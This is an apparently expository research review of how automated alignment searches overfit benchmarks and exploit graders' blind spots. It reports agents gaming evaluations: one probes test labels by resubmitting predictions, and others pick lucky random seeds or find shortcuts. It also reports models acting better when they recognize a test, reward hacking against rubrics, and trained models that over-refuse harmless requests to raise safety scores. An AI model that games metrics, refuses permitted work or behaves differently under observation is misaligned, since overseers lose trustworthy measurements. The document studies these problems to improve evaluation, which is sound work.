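A model can't influence the labels in an image benchmark, so developers can't train it on the grader's mistakes. With an alignment metric, they can reward the model for every answer that the judge approves, which reinforces any wording that the judge wrongly accepts. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a blind spot in the judge, while choosing among 100 variants can find a model that exploits one only if a variant already does. The judge will probably accept the same wording on new prompts, so the false gain carries over to a fresh test set.

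Chen and colleagues partly blocked this route by banning benchmark data from training. Almost all the methods trained on the model's own answers and on labels from fixed rules, so the benchmarks' graders mainly affected which methods the agents kept.

A language model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in ordinary use but to only 2% of prompts that resemble an evaluation. The numbers are the same as for the misjudged variant, and a fresh set of similar prompts would again give 2%. Here, though, the grader is right about every answer, so having people regrade them wouldn't reveal the 10% rate. Researchers would need answers from ordinary use, or test scenarios that the model can't tell apart from it.

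Research agents could make this problem worse by accident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the purpose of the evaluation to the model under test. In their work with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognize an evaluation. That safeguard depends on another metric, which has its own proxy gap.

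### The case for carrying the reassurance over

The argument that methods with short recipes overfit little applies to any metric that scores each example between 0 and 1, such as a failure rate. It bounds only the adaptivity gap. The supporting experiments by Bertran and colleagues included only one task close to alignment, the reward-model task.

The argument is weaker for small test sets and complicated methods. For a 32-token recipe and 200 prompts, the guaranteed margin is 98 points, so only the small gaps researchers have observed are reassuring. Alignment methods may also need longer recipes. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of each method, and the ratings rose during every search. The agents' best method against deception combined six kinds of training example in different proportions. Nobody has tested whether 32 tokens would be enough to reproduce it.

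An imperfect grader can still rank models correctly. The recorded rate is linear in *θ*, so if the grader's error rates are the same for every variant and it does better than chance, the variant with the fewest true failures also has the lowest recorded rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. By the equation, a model that is right 50% of the time would score 60% and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so the scores are wrong but still rank the two models correctly.

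A weak grader also shrinks the differences between models. If it catches one failure in five, true failure rates of 10% and 5% become measured rates of 2% and 1%. On 200 prompts, that is four failures against two, a gap small enough that chance can easily reverse the models' order.

The image replicates support the claim that rankings survive a change of test data, but they provide no evidence about graders whose error rates depend on the variant. If a grader catches every failure of a variant that fails 5% of the time, but records a failure rate of only 2% for a variant that truly fails 10% of the time, the worse variant will rank first. The order will be wrong on every fresh set too.

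### The case against

Allouah and Duchi object that benchmarks with several criteria can be much easier to overfit. Their objection concerns only the adaptivity gap, so fresh prompts with the same grader would expose this overfitting. It is a reason to check alignment metrics on fresh data more often.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't address the objection that graders are imperfect. The order-taking chatbot shows that automated checks on a working product can miss most of its problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges also become less reliable when they grade answers from different models. A search for better variants continually produces new models, so it is plausible that a grader's error rates differ between variants. These findings don't show that a search will choose a variant that the judge grades wrongly. Testing that requires an experiment in which an agent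 or a training process optimizes the metric while researchers measure the true property more accurately.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be common in automated alignment research. Developers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and count how often it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests. If training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The argument is theoretical and mainly concerns systems more capable than today's.

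Several pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Suppose each of three metrics has a 10% chance of being badly misleading. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%, but if all three use a judge with the same blind spot, it could be as high as 10%. A fresh test set scored by the old grader is still subject to all of that grader's flaws.

For many current metrics, people can measure the proxy gap by reading the answers. Reviewers who read 200 random answers from the misjudged variant would find about 20 harmful ones, while the grader had recorded four. This works because people can usually recognize a harmful answer. Bowkis and colleagues expect human review to be much less reliable when human judgment is systematically flawed, for example in deciding what a collection of test results implies about the safety of a more advanced system.

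## Experiments that optimize alignment metrics

To measure how much a grader's errors distort a search, researchers need a more accurate score that the search never uses. Collecting human judgments at every stage of an optimization is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large model in place of human judges.

### Optimizing against a reward model

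Reward models predict which answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called its scores "gold". They had this gold model choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and recorded the gold score, which they had not used in the optimization.

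They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

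$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the gold score's peak at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-*n* and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* gold score peaks when the method chooses among about 1,400 answers. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

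Random errors in the proxy can't produce a fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both following bell curves with an average of zero. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If *X* and *Z* vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length.

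Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The gold model is a substitute for people, so the experiment can't detect mistakes in the gold model's judgments.

### Later work on reward optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers as a substitute for the gold score.

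Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the gain in gold score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons, *σ* the spread of gold scores among answers and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the braces is smaller sets the limit. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and optimizing further risks making the answers worse.

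To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold score on 128 prompts outside the training data. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the growth remains uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only 40%.

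Developers now also use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with rubric grading. In a training run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

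*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the grader's part in such a gap more cleanly. It grades the answers a second time with a panel of three stronger models from different companies, using the panel's unanimous judgment on each criterion. The prompts, answers and rubrics stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the grader. The panel can also be wrong, but its members agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

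### Agents that train out alignment failures

Chen and colleagues let agents choose the optimization method, which people had chosen in the experiments above. For each of ten alignment failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods. Each method trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour. The score combined three to five benchmarks as a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero.

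For each of the ten failures, the researchers kept one benchmark secret from the agents. It had to test the same kind of misbehavior with different material. For deception, the agents optimized three parts of a benchmark called MASK, and the secret benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives models other reasons to deceive. The method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for every failure.

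The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the secret benchmark. Because this made the secret benchmark a validation set, the independent test was Petri, the automated auditor. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison. The methods also kept their advantage on the secret benchmarks when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

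These tests make it very unlikely that the gains were only luck. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and it doesn't show how much of the search score was real. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in a small follow-up. For two failures, they ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behavior.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a text) |
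|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method already achieved almost all of the benefit. On deception, the winner did slightly worse than the middle method, but the margin of error runs from 0.7 points better to 1.1 points worse. The researchers offer three explanations: further optimizing for the benchmarks may bring no more improvement, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may continue too slowly to show up across four methods. Adaptive overfitting is also possible, though they don't list it. If the winner led partly because the 200 or so test prompts happened not to expose its mistakes, its extra points would not appear in an audit. New prompts from the original benchmarks would help distinguish this from the other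 explanations.

### Gains on one benchmark that do not carry over

Chen and colleagues also ran searches that optimized a single benchmark. The table shows the share of the possible improvement achieved on that benchmark. For jailbreaks, the share is for the median agent's best method.

| Failure | Benchmark optimized | Improvement on it | Change on benchmarks the agents did not optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
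| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection | 70.9% | −11.9% and 2.0% of the possible improvement |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench | 69.3% | Average score within 0.03 of the untrained model's |
| Jailbreaks | JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Same |
| Jailbreaks | StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Same |

Luck alone might account for about 18% of the possible improvement, so it can't explain most of these lost gains. The models had probably learned to handle one benchmark's style of prompt. An ImageNetV2-style replicate, with new prompts in the same style, would therefore confirm the gain and miss the problem that the other benchmarks exposed.

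A model can also score well on a safety benchmark by refusing more requests. In the HarmBench and StrongREJECT searches, the methods that the researchers rejected because they made models refuse harmless requests had closed far more of the gap than the accepted methods. One trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The same thing happened in a search for methods that reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. Twelve agents worked for a week, using Petri scores as their metric. The best accepted model scored 21.6 out of 100, where 100 would mean perfect behavior. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model.

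The checks on general ability had 200 to 300 questions each, so they could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so Petri could not also serve as an independent test.

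### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them on the benchmarks that the agents had optimized. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behavior on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

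The comparison between people and agents favors the agents, because the people submitted each idea once without seeing a score, while the agents adapted roughly 150 methods to the same benchmarks. Any overfitting to those benchmarks therefore raised only the agents' scores. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. A fairer test would score both groups' methods on a benchmark that neither had used.

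### Training a strong model with a weak one

In another 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a different alignment problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a small-scale version of this, the researchers trained a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Their metric is the performance gap recovered,

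$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $A_{\text{student}}$ is the accuracy of the strong model after this training, $A_{\text{weak}}$ the accuracy of its weak teacher and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. A value of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

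The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents didn't have the test labels, but they could request as many scores as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. It also allowed a much simpler attack than flip-and-vote. The agents picked the five test examples they were least sure about. To find each label, an agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only its answer to that example, and kept whichever answer gave the higher score. On a test set of 1,000 examples, each changed answer moves accuracy by a tenth of a point, so added noise of the kind Dwork and colleagues proposed would largely hide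 the difference.

Agents also trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the version that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. The researchers found that submission limits prevented such tricks only when they were very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Chen and colleagues later avoided the label attack by having agents submit a trained model instead of predictions.

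Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data, allowing some retuning of the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much weaker there. The researchers also adapted a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise.

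When agents worked directly on the mathematics and coding tasks, they found shortcuts that made the weak teacher unnecessary. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In coding, agents grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them, or ran the code to see if it worked. Some of these methods also scored well on test data from a different source, because the same shortcuts worked there. The researchers found the problem by looking at what the agents did, not from the held-out scores.

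### Held-out prompts and recognized tests

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, tested on whole categories of request that they had held back. Their agent, A3, starts from one example of bad behavior, writes groups of similar requests and tunes a model's training over 30 rounds to reduce failures, checking its progress on a validation set. The held-out groups differ clearly from those used for training and validation. After training against sycophancy, a 7-billion-parameter model failed on 5.3% of the held-out requests, close to the 5% target. From the numbers they report, the held-out set contained only about 100 such requests, so the margin of error is about four points.

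On a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, the same model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, so the improvement carried over but much of the problem remained. Results on the held-out requests were more favorable, perhaps because A3 had written those requests too and the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4, graded them.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI used a wider range of unfamiliar tests. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They tested one training method rather than searching over many. On 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

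That improvement persisted after a large change of environment, but the models often recognized in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers also found evidence that this recognition reduced covert actions, and could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

### A design for the missing replication

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by its original procedure and rescored models on it. None of these studies did the same for an alignment benchmark and the models from an automated search. The next table compares the checks these studies used with that kind of replication.

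| Check | Prompts | Source of the prompts | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge panel for rubric training | Same | Same | Different |
| Secret benchmarks of Chen and colleagues | New | Mostly different | Mostly different |
| Petri audits of their chosen methods | New | Different | Different |
| A3's held-out requests | New | Different | Same |
| ImageNetV2-style replicate | New | Same | Same |

Changing the source makes a test more demanding, and a gain that survives it is more useful. However, a smaller gain on a different source could result from overfitting, harder prompts or a different grader. Only new prompts from the same source with the same grader would measure the adaptivity gap. The study would need these steps:

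1. Before the search, collect several thousand prompts by one written procedure and split them at random. Give the agents scores on about 200 of them and hide the rest.
2. Save every model that the agents submit, including the failures.
3. After the search, score models from the top, middle and bottom of the leaderboard on the hidden prompts, with the same grader and settings.
4. Have people regrade a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them.
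5. Test the same models on requests from ordinary use, or on scenarios that they can't tell apart from it.
6. Repeat the whole search several times, with limits of perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 submissions.

A random split avoids the distribution gap that complicated ImageNetV2. For an existing benchmark, the researchers would instead have to build a new set of prompts. They should then also score models not tuned on the original prompts, because a drop in those models' scores would show that the new prompts are harder.

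If the leading models score lower on the hidden prompts and the mid-ranked ones don't, the search has overfitted. If scores don't drop but the human graders find more failures, the grader has a proxy gap. If the human graders agree with the scores but the models behave worse in ordinary use, the models may be recognizing the tests.

One search on one benchmark would not be enough. A score on 200 prompts has a typical error of up to 3.5 points, and a score on a hidden set of 2,000 has an error of about one point, so a three-point gap between the two scores for a single model could easily be chance. Averaging over 40 benchmarks, about the number Chen and colleagues used, would reduce the typical error of the gap to about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect an average inflation of little more than one point. The repeated searches would show whether that inflation grows with the number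 of submissions.
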